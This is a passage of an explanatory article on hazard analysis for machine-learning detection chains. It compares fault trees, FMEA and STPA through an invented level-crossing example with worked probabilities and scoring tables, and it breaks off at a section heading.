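# Component-level and systems-theoretic hazard analysis for machine-learning detection chains

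## What a detection chain is and what a hazard analysis does

A detection chain is a sequence of equipment, software and people that turns sensor data into an action. A sensor records a scene, and a detector, a machine-learning model trained on labelled examples, marks the objects it finds. A tracker links those marks over time, an alert goes out, and a person or a machine acts on it. Engineers build or propose such chains for cars, railways, airfields and fire alarms, so a mistake in the chain can kill someone.

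In a hazard analysis, engineers work out how a system could hurt people, ideally before it does, and what they should therefore change or require. They disagree about which of several methods suits a chain with a learned model in the middle and a person near the end.

### The level-crossing example

In this invented example, a fixed camera films a level crossing. A detector searches each frame for people. A tracker confirms a person once the detector has found that person in 3 out of 5 frames. Confirmation raises an alert on the screen of a dispatcher, who can order an approaching train to stop.

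People who are not on shift when the alert comes also affect what happens at the crossing. One team collects the images and trains the model. The railway's management decides how the dispatchers work, including how much other work they have. A regulator decides what the railway must show before it may use the system.

Real proposals look much like this. Yan and Bengtsson (2026), in *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions*, report that most surveillance cameras at crossings are ordinary colour cameras, that staff have traditionally done much of the watching, and that researchers have developed learned detectors to reduce the need for it. *Smart Railway Obstruction Detection System using IoT and Computer Vision* (2026) proposes a design with no dispatcher, in which a motion sensor and an ultrasonic check wake a camera, a small computer beside the track classifies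 the image, and a radio message travels along the line to a device that alerts the train driver. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, describes an aviation chain consisting of a camera on a taxiing aircraft, a learned detector for "No Entry" signs, a confirmation step, and a warning to the flight crew.

### How the stages work

The choice of sensor largely determines what a detection chain can detect. Inductive loops (buried wires that respond to metal) work in fog and heavy rain, but Yan and Bengtsson note that they effectively cannot detect pedestrians. Cameras can detect people, but they perform worse in snow, rain and darkness. A single camera also gives no depth, so a shadow on the road can look like an obstacle.

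For each frame, the detector produces a list of boxes, each with a label ("person") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score is usually not a probability, although it looks like one. Engineers set a confidence threshold, and the system ignores every box that scores below it; the railway proposal with the trackside radio uses 0.5 for people. Yan and Bengtsson point out that these detectors cannot find kinds of object that nobody labelled in the training images, so a detector that has learned only people and vehicles cannot detect a fallen rock.

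*Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking* (Yang, Shim and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard tracking method. The tracker uses each track's recent motion to predict where the object should appear in the new frame. It then measures how much each predicted box overlaps each new detection and pairs boxes with detections to get the best overall match. An unmatched detection starts a provisional track, which becomes confirmed only after it has lasted a minimum number of frames. The tracker continues an unmatched track by prediction alone and drops it if no detection matches it within a set number of frames. The 3-in-5 rule at the invented crossing is a variant that *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls M/N logic, which requires M hits in the last N frames, in any order.

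People then need time to respond to the detection. Pai's aircraft taxis at up to about 15 metres a second, and Pai allows the pilot 3 seconds to react. The aircraft therefore covers about 46 metres before the pilot brakes, which is more than half of the 85 metres at which the chain has to start detecting the sign. The delay is longer at the level crossing, because the dispatcher has to notice the alert, believe it and reach the driver before the train begins to slow down.

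### Missed detections, false alerts and lost tracks

A missed detection occurs when a person is in view but the detector produces no box above the threshold for that person. A false alert is an alert raised when nobody is there. A lost track occurs when the tracker stops following a person who has not left, perhaps because a passing van hid them for too many frames. If the system withdraws an alert when its track ends, the alert disappears from the dispatcher's screen while the person is still on the rails.

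Lowering the threshold makes the detector miss fewer people but produce more false alerts, such as boxes drawn around shadows. Sandireddy (2026) measured this tradeoff in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, running two publicly available detectors on 4,306 test images and counting an alarm whenever at least one box reached the threshold.

| Detector | Threshold | Fire or smoke images missed | False alarms on the other images |
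|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.25 | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| YOLOv8n | 0.5 | 17.3% | 0.7% |
| YOLOv5s | 0.25 | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| YOLOv5s | 0.5 | 8.4% | 0.9% |

These results come from still pictures of fire and smoke in one dataset, so the percentages should not be applied to people at a crossing. Two findings probably do carry over. First, the same threshold can give different miss rates in different detectors. At 0.5, one detector misses twice as many images as the other, and a user without labelled test data could not know this. Second, false alarms rise steeply as the limit on misses gets stricter. When Sandireddy chose thresholds to hold misses to 1%, false alarms under the same rule rose to 9.2% for YOLOv8n and 6.9% for YOLOv5s. Some misses would have occurred at any threshold, because the detector drew no box even at a score of 0.001.

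An overall detection rate can also hide weaker performance on some kinds of image. With thresholds set to catch 95% of fire and smoke images overall, both detectors caught only about 91 to 92% of the images that showed smoke alone, which is often the first sign of a fire. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem in pedestrian detection. The usual benchmark leaves out pedestrians who are largely hidden according to its box data, which can include someone standing directly in front of the car. The paper proposes a separate score for clearly visible people within braking distance (22 metres for a car at 30 km/h), because a miss there matters more than a miss in a distant crowd.

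The tracker also involves a trade-off between missing people and accepting false detections. If the crossing's detector finds a person in 90% of frames and its misses are random, any five frames have a better than 99% chance of containing the at least three detections the tracker needs. If it finds the person in only half the frames, the chance drops to 50%. The rule is very good at suppressing stray errors. If false detections occur at random in 2% of frames, always in the same spot, only about 8 in 100,000 sets of five frames would contain at least three.

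Errors at a real crossing tend to persist from frame to frame, though. Fog that hides a person in one frame hides them in the next, and a shadow shaped like a person keeps that shape until the sun moves. Someone half hidden behind a barrier may score low for as long as they stand there. *ByteTraX* (2026) points out that trackers considering only high-scoring boxes discard correct detections before matching begins. Yang and colleagues describe one tracker, ByteTrack, that avoids this by trying to match the low-scoring boxes as well.

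### Loss, hazard and failure

Safety engineers use some ordinary words in narrow senses that vary. In their STPA handbook, Leveson and Thomas (2018) define a loss as anything stakeholders will not accept, such as a death, an injury, property damage or a failed mission. They chose the word to cover what different industries call an accident, a mishap or an adverse event. When it is useful to distinguish an accident from a loss, the accident is the event (the train strikes the person) and the loss is its result (the person dies).

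A hazard precedes a loss, and Leveson and Thomas define it as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of surrounding conditions. At the invented crossing, one hazard is that a train keeps running towards it while a person is on it. The person may step clear and avoid a loss, but in the worst case they don't. A hazard has to be a state that the designers want to prevent, so "a train is running" does not qualify, because a railway exists to run trains. "The lens is dirty" does not qualify either, because it is a possible cause of a hazard. Leveson and Thomas warn against naming parts at this stage, because a list of hazards that mentions lenses tends to make people overlook causes that don't involve lenses.

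A component failure occurs when a part stops doing what its specification requires. Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines failure in general similarly, as "loss of ability to perform as required". A camera with a dead power supply has failed, and so has a frozen screen. It is harder to say whether a detector has failed if it runs exactly as built but misses a person in fog, because the answer depends on what the detector is required to do. Draft regulations in Sweden, as Yan and Bengtsson describe them, suggest that an obstacle detector must reliably find a human-sized object on the track and disregard paper and accumulated snow. If such a rule were in force, the detector could be measured against it.

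### What an analysis produces, and when

A hazard analysis identifies the causes that could lead a system to a hazardous state. It also yields safety requirements meant to block those causes and tests that check whether the requirements hold.

In Pai's aircraft example, the safety assessment allows the learned part of the chain to leave a "No Entry" sign unconfirmed in at most 1 in 5,000 taxi operations. From this limit, Pai derives two requirements: the chain must confirm a sign whenever at least 6 of 12 successive images contain a detection, and the detector may miss the sign in at most 1 in 10 images. If misses are independent, as Pai assumes, a detector that just meets the second requirement would leave a sign unconfirmed in about 1 in 20,000 operations, well within the limit. Pai also calculates that testing the detector's error rate to the chosen tolerance takes at least 26,393 independent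 and representative samples, but does not establish whether any detector meets the requirements.

Analysts can start a hazard analysis early and should continue it throughout the system's life. The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), a standard for system safety, covers hazards from design through testing and use to disposal. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting while the system is still a concept, so that the results can shape the design and avoid expensive rework. At the crossing, the analysis would begin before the team collected its training images. Engineers also have reason to revisit the analysis each time they retrain or replace a learned detector. For example, replacing Sandireddy's YOLOv5s with the YOLOv8n and leaving the threshold at 0.5 would have doubled the misses, even with no other changes.

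### The methods and the dispute

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the oldest of the three main methods, works forward from the ways each part can fail. It goes back to a 1949 US military procedure. Fault tree analysis (FTA) works backward from an unwanted event to its causes. H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories developed it in 1962 for a US Air Force study of the Minuteman missile's launch control system. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) examines the commands that people and machines give. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts STPA to systems that learn by trial and error, traces the method to a 2012 book by Nancy Leveson and a 2018 handbook.

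Analysts disagree about where to look for hazards. In the component tradition, which includes FMEA and FTA, the analyst takes the system apart, asks how each part can fail, and works out which failures or combinations of failures do harm. Leveson and Thomas argue that this misses too much in systems full of software and people, because accidents also happen when every part meets its specification but the parts interact badly. They treat safety as a control problem. Somebody or something must keep the system out of hazardous states, and an accident means that this control was inadequate. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) gives much the same reason for using STPA on a medical robot. Suppose that the camera, detector, tracker and screen at the crossing all meet their specifications, but the dispatcher has stopped looking at the screen after a month of alerts about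 shadows. An analyst who starts from failed equipment would miss this cause of a hazard, which an analyst who starts from control would find. The component tradition can cover more than failed equipment, though its critics sometimes describe it more narrowly. Pai, who uses fault trees, counts unintended interactions and mistakes in the requirements among the causes of failure. Both sides can therefore accept that the dispatcher matters. The open question is whether an analysis that starts with parts will reliably identify the dispatcher's role.

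## The case for component-level analysis: fault trees and FMEA

A fault tree for the level crossing can include the dispatcher from the start, because a dispatcher who doesn't respond to an alert counts as a cause, just as a failed camera does.

Much of the published defence of fault trees and FMEA comes from the people who wrote the handbooks on them. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) is the written version of a course on system safety that more than 200 staff and contractors of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had taken since 1975. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) revises and extends it for NASA. *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), from the German car industry's association, VDA, recommends both methods for software in cars, including AI models.

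### Drawing the tree

Stamatelatos and colleagues divide fault tree analysis into eight steps. In the first five, the analyst states the purpose of the analysis, defines the unwanted event at the head of the tree (the top event), and decides which causes to include, how much detail to go into and what ground rules to follow, such as how to name events. The analyst draws the tree in the sixth step, then evaluates it and explains the results to the people who have to act on them.

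If the top event is wrong, the whole analysis is wrong. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that analysts get it wrong "a surprising number of times", sometimes because they never checked the definition with the person who needed the answer. If the top event at the crossing is "no stop order while a person is on the track", the tree leaves out orders that come too late. A dispatcher who orders the train to stop when it is 50 metres away has given a stop order, but the person may still die. To include late orders, the analyst has to write "no stop order in time for the train to stop before the crossing".

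False alerts also fall outside this tree, because a fault tree covers only the causes of its own top event. Unnecessary train stops need a separate tree. Even a large system may need only a few trees. Analysts drew three for the Minuteman missile, covering inadvertent programmed launch, accidental motor ignition and faulty launch.

In drawing the tree, the analyst looks for the immediate causes of each event and resists jumping to the root causes. Stamatelatos and colleagues illustrate this with a tap that gives no water. A burst main may turn out to be the reason, but the immediate causes are a blockage in the tap or a lack of water reaching it. The analyst considers both before moving one step up the pipe, and so is less likely to skip a cause on the way. The same procedure at the crossing gives this tree:

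- No stop order while a person is on the track, because
  - the dispatcher has an alert and does not respond, OR
  - the dispatcher has no alert, because
    - the system raised an alert but did not deliver it, OR
    - the system raised no alert, because
      - images arrived but the tracker did not confirm the person, OR
      - the system lost the image.

The words in capitals are gates. The event above an OR gate happens if at least one of the events directly below it happens, while the event above an AND gate happens only if all the events directly below it happen. Some trees also use a priority AND gate, which requires the events to happen in a particular order. The basic events are the four that the analyst does not break down further (no response, no delivery, no confirmation, no image).

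The analyst could divide these further, but Stamatelatos and colleagues advise stopping at the level where good failure data exist, under the maxim "too much detail, too much uncertainty". The railway could play recorded clips through the detector and tracker and count how often they fail to confirm a person, but it has no comparable way to get a failure rate for a single layer of the model. The analyst also has to keep loops out of the tree. If a controller can fail because of bad feedback, and the feedback can go bad because of the controller, Stamatelatos and colleagues tell the analyst to count only the internal failures of whichever one sends the signal.

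### Minimal cut sets

A cut set is a set of basic events that together are enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any event would leave a set that is no longer enough. The crossing's fault tree connects all its basic events through OR gates, so it has four minimal cut sets of one event each. The chain therefore has four single points of failure, including the dispatcher.

Finding the minimal cut sets takes some algebra once a tree contains AND gates. Suppose the railway adds a second camera, so that the system loses the image only if both cameras go dark. Each camera goes dark if it breaks or if its power supply dies, and both run off the same supply. The tree then reads:

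(camera 1 breaks OR supply dies) AND (camera 2 breaks OR supply dies)

This reduces to:

supply dies OR (camera 1 breaks AND camera 2 breaks)

This system has two minimal cut sets: failure of the power supply alone, and failure of both cameras together. Failure of camera 1 and the supply would also black out the picture, but that set is not minimal because the supply failure is enough by itself. The second camera therefore gives no protection against a power cut, which someone looking at a drawing of two cameras might not notice.

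The reduction works only if the supply has the same name in both places. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that if an analyst gives one event two names, the calculation will treat a single failure as a double one. They also advise analysts to be suspicious of any cut set made up of identical parts, since a common cause, such as a manufacturing defect or bad weather, could disable all of them.

### Probabilities at the crossing

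If the basic events are independent, the probability of the event above an AND gate is the product of the probabilities below it:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

For an OR gate, it is easiest to calculate the chance that nothing goes wrong and subtract that from 1:

P(A or B) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B))

When the probabilities are small, adding them gives nearly the same answer. The sum is slightly too high because it double-counts cases where two things go wrong together. Analysts usually sum over minimal cut sets.

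The probabilities below are invented, and each refers to one occasion when a person is on the track as a train approaches. The tracker's figure is close to the 0.0086 that the 3-in-5 rule gives if the detector finds the person in 90% of frames and its misses are random.

| Basic event | Probability | Share of the sum | Top event if this one never happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image lost | 0.0001 | 0.2% | 0.0596 |
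| Track not confirmed | 0.01 | 16.6% | 0.0502 |
| Alert not delivered | 0.0001 | 0.2% | 0.0596 |
| Dispatcher does not respond | 0.05 | 83.1% | 0.0102 |

The exact probability of the top event is 1 − (0.9999 × 0.99 × 0.9999 × 0.95) = 0.0597, and the sum of the four failure probabilities is 0.0602. The train therefore gets no order to stop on about 6 occasions in 100.

The dispatcher contributes most of the top event's probability. A flawless camera and a flawless network together would reduce it only from 0.0597 to 0.0595, while a dispatcher who always responded would reduce it to 0.0102. Stamatelatos and colleagues also describe an importance measure based on how far the top event's probability rises if a basic event is certain to happen. All four events rank equally on this measure, because any one of them alone raises the probability to 1. An event's share of the sum helps identify where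 improvement would reduce risk most, while the other measure shows which protections are most important for the railway to maintain.

Suppose the railway now has the system send a stop order automatically if the dispatcher has not responded within ten seconds, and that this backup fails 2% of the time. The dispatcher's failure and the backup's failure go under an AND gate, with a combined probability of 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, and the probability of the top event drops to 0.0112. The tracker now accounts for almost nine tenths of that probability, so further training for dispatchers would barely reduce it.

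The railway can also compare the result with a target. If it will accept at most 1 missed stop order in 100 such occasions, 0.0112 is slightly too high. The other cut sets account for 0.0012, which leaves 0.0088 for the tracker. This gives the team that trains the model a requirement it can test, much as Pai's limit for the taxiing aircraft did. The detector with random misses would narrowly pass, at 0.0086, though real misses tend to persist from frame to frame. The backup also lets false alerts stop trains without anyone's approval, a new problem that this tree cannot show.

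### FMEA, row by row

An FMEA is a table with a row for each way a part or function can fail. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) sets out the procedure in seven steps. A team lists the part's functions and the ways each can fail (the failure modes). For each mode, the team records the effect, the cause and the existing controls. It scores how severe the effect is, how often the cause occurs and how well the controls detect the problem. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number and uses it to decide which modes to act on first.

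Each score runs from 1 to 10. In the usual convention a high score is bad in all three columns, so a 10 for detection means that the controls are least likely to catch the problem. Here are three invented rows for the crossing:

| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Misses a person | No alert, and the train may hit the person | 9 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
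| Detector | Raises a false alert | The train stops for nothing | 3 | 8 | 2 | 48 |
| Camera | Picture goes dark | No alert, and the train may hit a person | 9 | 2 | 2 | 36 |

The missed person scores 6 for detection because nothing appears on the dispatcher's screen. A false alert is easy to recognise if the dispatcher can look at the picture, and a black picture is even easier.

VDA's version has more preparation and follow-up. Before scoring anything, the team maps the parts and their functions and links the possible malfunctions into a network. Afterwards, it names a responsible person and a deadline for each extra safeguard, and scores occurrence and detection again once the safeguard is in place. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applies a five-step version to a car system that detects obstacles with radar and a camera, warns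 the driver, and brakes if the driver does not react. In one of its examples, the failure mode is unnecessary braking, the cause is a defect in the software that determines brake pressure, and the effect is a possible crash with another car.

The same event can appear in several rows under different headings. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of a fuel valve that cannot open because corrosion makes its actuator bind, so no fuel flows. The stuck valve is an effect for the actuator's designer and a cause for the fuel system's designer. At the crossing, condensation on the lens blurs the image, which makes the detector miss someone, so no alert goes out. The camera's supplier would enter the blurred image as an effect, and the team that trains the detector would enter it as a cause.

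Separating failure modes can change a risk estimate considerably. Stamatelatos and colleagues take two amplifiers working in parallel, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If any failure of either amplifier brought down the system, the chance of losing it would be about 2 in 1,000. They assume that 90% of failures leave an open circuit, which the other amplifier can cover, and treat only the remaining 10% as critical. The chance of losing the system to a single failure is then 2 in 10,000.

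Both amplifiers could still fail open at the same time. An FMEA does not cover this, because each row considers only one failure. The omission hardly matters here, since the chance is below 1 in a million if the two fail independently, but it can matter a great deal in a system whose safety depends on backups. Sulaman and colleagues describe the restriction to single causes as a general limitation of FMEA, which fault trees help to offset. FMEA in turn covers effects that a particular tree leaves out, such as the false alert, which is in the table above but not in the tree for "no stop order".

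### What is wrong with the risk priority number

The table ranks the dark camera, which could lead to a death, below the false alert, which delays a train. A team with time for only two rows would not address the dark camera.

The scores are ranks, so multiplying them is misleading. A severity of 9 is worse than a severity of 3, but not necessarily three times as bad. Multiplication assumes that it is, and so lets a low score for occurrence or detection offset a high one for severity in that proportion. The order is also sensitive to small changes in the scores. If the team had given the dark camera a 3 for detection instead of a 2, its number would have been 54, and it would have ranked above the false alert.

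Teams can also score the detection column backwards. Rismani and colleagues describe the scale as running from least to most likely to be detected. Sulaman and colleagues, who use scores from 1 to 5, give a 5 to a cause that the controls will very probably catch. Both papers then multiply as usual, so a problem that is easier to catch gets a higher risk number. Reversing the detection scores in the crossing table (so that 2 becomes 9 and 6 becomes 5) gives the false alert 216, the missed person 180 and the dark camera 162. The false alert now ranks first, although the judgments behind the scores have not changed.

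In 2019 the Automotive Industry Action Group, a North American industry body, and VDA published a joint FMEA handbook that dropped the risk priority number. Teams still give the three scores, but they look up the combination in a table that assigns a high, medium or low priority for action. The table gives the most weight to severity, followed by occurrence and then detection. The missed person gets a high priority. The dark camera gets a low one despite its severity of 9, because it is rare and easy to notice, and the false alert is also low. The dark camera, which could be fatal, used to rank below the false alert and now ranks equal to it, so the team still has to read the severity column.

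This defect is in the scoring, so a team can drop the scores and keep the list of failure modes, causes, effects and controls, which doesn't depend on them. Stamatelatos and colleagues think a worse danger is that the work turns into filling in forms, which they call completely futile. They also think it foolhardy to expect one analyst to cover all the faults of a complex system.

### Why engineers rely on these methods

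Stamatelatos and colleagues begin their defence by justifying the study of failure, on the grounds that people agree more easily about failure than about success. People might argue for years over whether an aircraft that flies fast but carries less than planned is a success, but nobody disputes that a crash is a failure. At the crossing, the railway and its supplier may disagree about what detection rate is good enough, but both would call it a failure if someone stood on the track and no stop order went out.

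Other people can also check the analysis. Each minimal cut set is a claim that certain events together are enough to cause the top event. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend checking the smallest sets against the system's diagrams, then checking whether the tree includes recorded past failures and, if not, why. Some claims about the crossing would be easy to test. An engineer could unplug the network cable, have a colleague stand in front of the camera, and see whether the dispatcher's screen shows a fault.

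The methods also help people decide what to fix. Stamatelatos and colleagues say that often only 10% to 20% of the basic events contribute significantly to the top event's probability, so money spent on the rest does little for safety. They add that fault trees have allowed some organisations to cut their resource use by as much as 40% without making the top event more likely. They don't name the applications, so that figure is hard to assess. The general point holds at the crossing, where the tree gives a clear reason not to spend the safety budget on a better camera.

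This argument holds only if the probabilities are justified. VDA, which recommends fault trees, says that reliable failure statistics usually don't exist for software, so the method is mainly useful there for finding critical paths and weak points. The crossing would have the same four single points of failure whatever the probabilities were. But without probabilities, the railway would not know that the dispatcher matters five times as much as the tracker, and it could not compare the system with a target.

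Component-level analysis also suits the way companies divide up work. One firm supplies the camera, another trains the detector, a third runs the network, and the railway employs the dispatcher. Each can take responsibility for its own rows of the FMEA or its own branch of the fault tree, and the top event connects the branches. Engineers have long known that faults can be missed where one organisation's work meets another's. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe fault hazard analysis, a relative of FMEA developed for projects with many participants and now seldom used by itself. It has one column for upstream parts that could have caused the fault and another for outside conditions that the part is sensitive to. Some extended FMEAs still use these ideas.

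Defenders can also point to decades of use, although adoption was uneven. Early in the Apollo programme, an estimate of the chance of getting astronauts to the moon and back was so low that it put NASA off such calculations. The agency relied on FMEA and other methods without probabilities until the Challenger accident in 1986, then began to make more use of fault trees and of probabilistic risk assessment, in which analysts combine many trees to estimate the risk of whole sequences of events. The nuclear industry had turned to probabilistic risk assessment after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The method can handle very large systems; an assessment of the Space Shuttle can involve tens of thousands of accident sequences and hundreds of fault trees.

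Stamatelatos and colleagues use the Apollo story to argue for putting numbers on risk, but it only partly supports them. The moon landings succeeded despite the discouraging estimate, and the story doesn't show that a fault tree would have prevented the loss of Challenger. The long use of fault trees and FMEA is good evidence that engineers can carry out these analyses and that regulators can use the results, but weaker evidence that the analyses find most of the hazards. Stamatelatos and colleagues say that a fault tree contains only the faults its analyst considers realistic, and VDA says that FMEA cannot guarantee completeness.

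### People and weather as basic events

The handbooks apply fault trees and FMEA to more than broken parts. Stamatelatos and colleagues distinguish a failure from a fault, which is more broadly any unwanted state of a part at the wrong time. In their example, a drawbridge lifts because its attendant gave the command at the wrong moment. The bridge has not failed, since it is supposed to open on command, but its opening is still a fault. It belongs in the tree along with the attendant, whom they count as part of the system.

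VDA takes a similar view of software. One of its example top events is a driver assistance system failing to detect an obstacle. It suggests looking for causes such as wrong requirements, logic errors, bad timing and incorrect sensor values, none of which requires anything to break. Its basic events can be outside influences or human errors, such as misconfiguring the system. Engineers have also adapted both methods to learned models, though they disagree about whether a wrong detection is a component failure.

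Weather can go into the crossing's tree through an AND gate. Suppose fog covers the crossing on 1% of the occasions that matter, and the tracker leaves half of the people unconfirmed in fog. The branch "fog AND track not confirmed in fog" has a probability of 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. Fog would then account for half of the tracker's total of 0.01, even though there is no fog on 99% of those occasions. This branch gives the railway a reason to consider a different sensor or a speed limit in fog, as well as a better model.

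Human errors can enter the tree in several places. A technician might clean the camera and leave it pointing at the sky. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend generally showing such an error separately from a breakdown, because the camera still works and the problem can be fixed differently. They say that an error must always be a separate event if it can disable two or more parts, as when the same technician misaligns both cameras. Analysts also routinely include errors of omission, such as the dispatcher not responding, as basic events.

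The handbook's ground rules limit what goes into a fault tree, and these limits matter for a detection chain. They advise against modelling errors of commission, which are unforeseen wrong actions, because the possibilities are almost endless and their probabilities are hard to assess. They also exclude conditions outside those a part was designed for, unless the analyst can justify including them. If the camera's specification covers only light fog, an analyst who follows the rules could leave out dense fog, even though that is when the detector is most likely to miss someone. The tree would include a dispatcher who ignores an alert, but probably not one who dismisses a true alert as another shadow or stops the wrong train. An analyst who thinks of these actions can add them, but the ground rules give no reason to look for them.

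## The case for systems-theoretic analysis: STAMP and STPA

An analyst using STPA looks for wrong actions from the start, including the dispatcher stopping the wrong train or dismissing a true alert. STPA is based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), Nancy Leveson's account of why accidents happen. Leveson and Thomas describe STAMP as a set of assumptions about causes and STPA as a procedure for applying those assumptions to a system before it hurts anyone.

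In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), Leveson bases her argument for STAMP on the claim that safety is a property of a whole system and is distinct from reliability, so a system can be unsafe even if its parts are reliable. She concludes that explaining accidents requires an account of control as well as failure. An engineer could accept her premises and still doubt that the conclusion adds much to existing practice.

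### Safety as a property of the whole

*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of a valve in an industrial plant. An engineer can judge the valve's reliability by examining it, but can't tell from that whether the plant is safe. Safety depends on how the valve's behaviour affects the other equipment, and often on what surrounds the plant, so the same valve can be safe in one plant and dangerous in another.

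Leveson and Thomas accept that analysing parts separately often works. Weighing the pieces of a complicated object and adding up the results, for example, gives the weight of the whole. The approach works if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as they do in the system, and don't influence each other through feedback loops, and if analysts can examine their interactions two at a time. Leveson and Thomas think these conditions held closely enough for older electromechanical systems but often don't hold for systems full of software.

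The level crossing probably violates several of them. A dispatcher who responds to 95% of alerts in a trial may respond to fewer after months of alerts about shadows. The crossing's fault tree gave the tracker a 1% chance of not confirming a person and the dispatcher a 5% chance of not responding, and treated the two as independent. Suppose the model team lowers the detector's threshold, which halves the tracker's chance of not confirming a person to 0.5%. The extra false alerts reduce the dispatcher's trust, and the chance of no response rises to 7%. The chance that no stop order goes out rises from 6.0% to 7.5%, even though the detector now finds more people.

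The fault tree gives the right answer once somebody enters the 7%. But nothing in the tree connects the threshold to the dispatcher, so the analyst must already know about the connection.

### Reliable but unsafe, safe but unreliable

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson concludes that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". Her main example of reliable parts in an unsafe system is the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors on the legs detected a landing. The legs also produced false signals when they unfolded during the descent. Engineers expected this noise but left it out of the software's requirements. The software treated the noise as a landing and shut down the engines while the spacecraft was still about 40 metres above the surface. Both the legs and the software had worked as specified.

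An unreliable part can be safe. In an old type of railway signal, a cable held up the arm, and weights pulled the arm to "stop" if the cable broke. A cable that broke every month would have delayed many trains without endangering any of them. Reliability and safety can also conflict. Strengthening a pressure tank makes it burst less often, but when it does burst, the higher pressure can cause more damage.

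A fault tree with "engines shut down before landing" as its top event could include the false signals in the Mars example. Somebody left a requirement out, and VDA includes wrong requirements among the causes an analyst should look for. Leveson calls FMEA inappropriate for safety analysis, but she partly allows for this use of fault trees, which she says are inadequate "if they focus on component failure". The Mars example therefore shows only that combining the failure rates of the legs and the software would have given a reassuring number, and that an analyst who just asked how each part could break would have missed the cause.

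Dulac and colleagues extend the argument to organisations with the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized after leaving Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. Those responsible for the ship, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable had each made decisions without knowing how those decisions would combine. The ship's open car deck made loading easy but let water spread across it. The ramp at Zeebrugge could not reach the upper deck at high spring tides, so crews filled ballast tanks to lower the bow. To keep to the schedule, the first officer left the car deck before anyone had closed the doors.

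This example is less clear-cut than the lander, because the crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep in his cabin, which is a failure by almost any definition. But that does not explain why the captain sailed. According to *Engineering a Safer World*, the captain could not see the doors from the wheelhouse, no indicator light there showed whether they were closed, and he assumed that they were.

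### Constraints, levels and feedback

The captain's position illustrates what Leveson means by a control problem. A ferry must not leave port with its bow doors open. Leveson calls this kind of rule a safety constraint, and somebody has to enforce it. In STAMP, an accident happens because the people and equipment responsible for a constraint did not enforce it. Component failures are still part of the explanation, since good control has to cope with them.

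Leveson distinguishes passive controls, such as fences and the weights on the railway signal, from active ones. A passive control protects people by being there. An active control has to detect a problem, measure something, interpret the measurement and respond, all before the loss occurs. The whole detection chain at the crossing is an active control, while a footbridge that let the railway close the crossing would be passive. Dulac and colleagues regard eliminating a hazard as one of the most effective approaches, and protection systems and redundancy as among the least effective and most expensive. An analyst who starts with the constraint "no train runs towards the crossing while a person is on it" can consider the footbridge, but one filling in an FMEA for the camera probably won't.

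Control operates at several levels. A legislature passes laws, a regulator sets conditions, a company sets policies, managers give instructions, and operators run equipment. Each level constrains the one below and needs feedback on whether the constraints are working. Control can fail because nobody is responsible for a constraint, an instruction is unsafe or ignored, or feedback is missing or misread.

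Different levels can also change at different speeds. Leveson gives the example of two US fighter jets that shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994. One of several factors in the accident was that the jets' new jam-resistant radios could not communicate with the helicopters' older ones. At the crossing, a model team might replace a detector within weeks, while changing a safety standard can take years.

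A controller acts on what it takes to be the state of the thing it controls, which STAMP calls its process model and which, for a person, is usually called a mental model. Feedback keeps the model accurate, so misleading feedback can lead a careful operator to do something dangerous. In several major accidents, including the one at Three Mile Island, the control room display showed that a valve had moved when it had not, because the designers had wired the display to show that power had reached the valve. The crossing's screen could mislead the dispatcher in a similar way, because an empty list of alerts might mean that nobody is there or that fog is hiding someone.

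Missing feedback can also change how people behave. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose pedals often broke, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. The software did not reproduce the small dip of the nose that pilots feel when an aircraft comes to a halt, so they pressed harder and for longer. Adding the missing movement would let pilots feel when to stop pressing, whereas stronger pedals would have treated only the symptom.

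### Losses, hazards and constraints at the crossing

STPA has four steps. The analyst defines the purpose of the analysis, models the control structure, identifies unsafe control actions, and works out the scenarios that could lead to them or prevent safe actions from taking effect.

The first step begins with losses and hazards. Here is a short list for the crossing, using the numbering style in the STPA handbook:

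- L-1: Someone at the crossing or on a train dies or suffers an injury.
- L-2: The railway cannot run its service.
- H-1: A train keeps running towards the crossing while a person is on it. This can lead to L-1.
- H-2: A train makes an emergency stop when the track is clear. This can lead to L-1, because passengers may fall, and to L-2.

The analyst inverts each hazard to get a constraint. H-1 becomes "a train must not keep running towards the crossing while a person is on it", and H-2 becomes "a train must not make an emergency stop when the track is clear". Leveson and Thomas also recommend constraints that limit the harm if a hazard occurs. One for the crossing might be that a train too close to stop in time must still slow down as much as it can.

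None of these constraints mentions a camera or a dispatcher, so other solutions remain possible. The list also shows that the first two constraints conflict. The railway could satisfy the first by stopping every train, or the second by never stopping any, so it has to design for both together.

### The control structure

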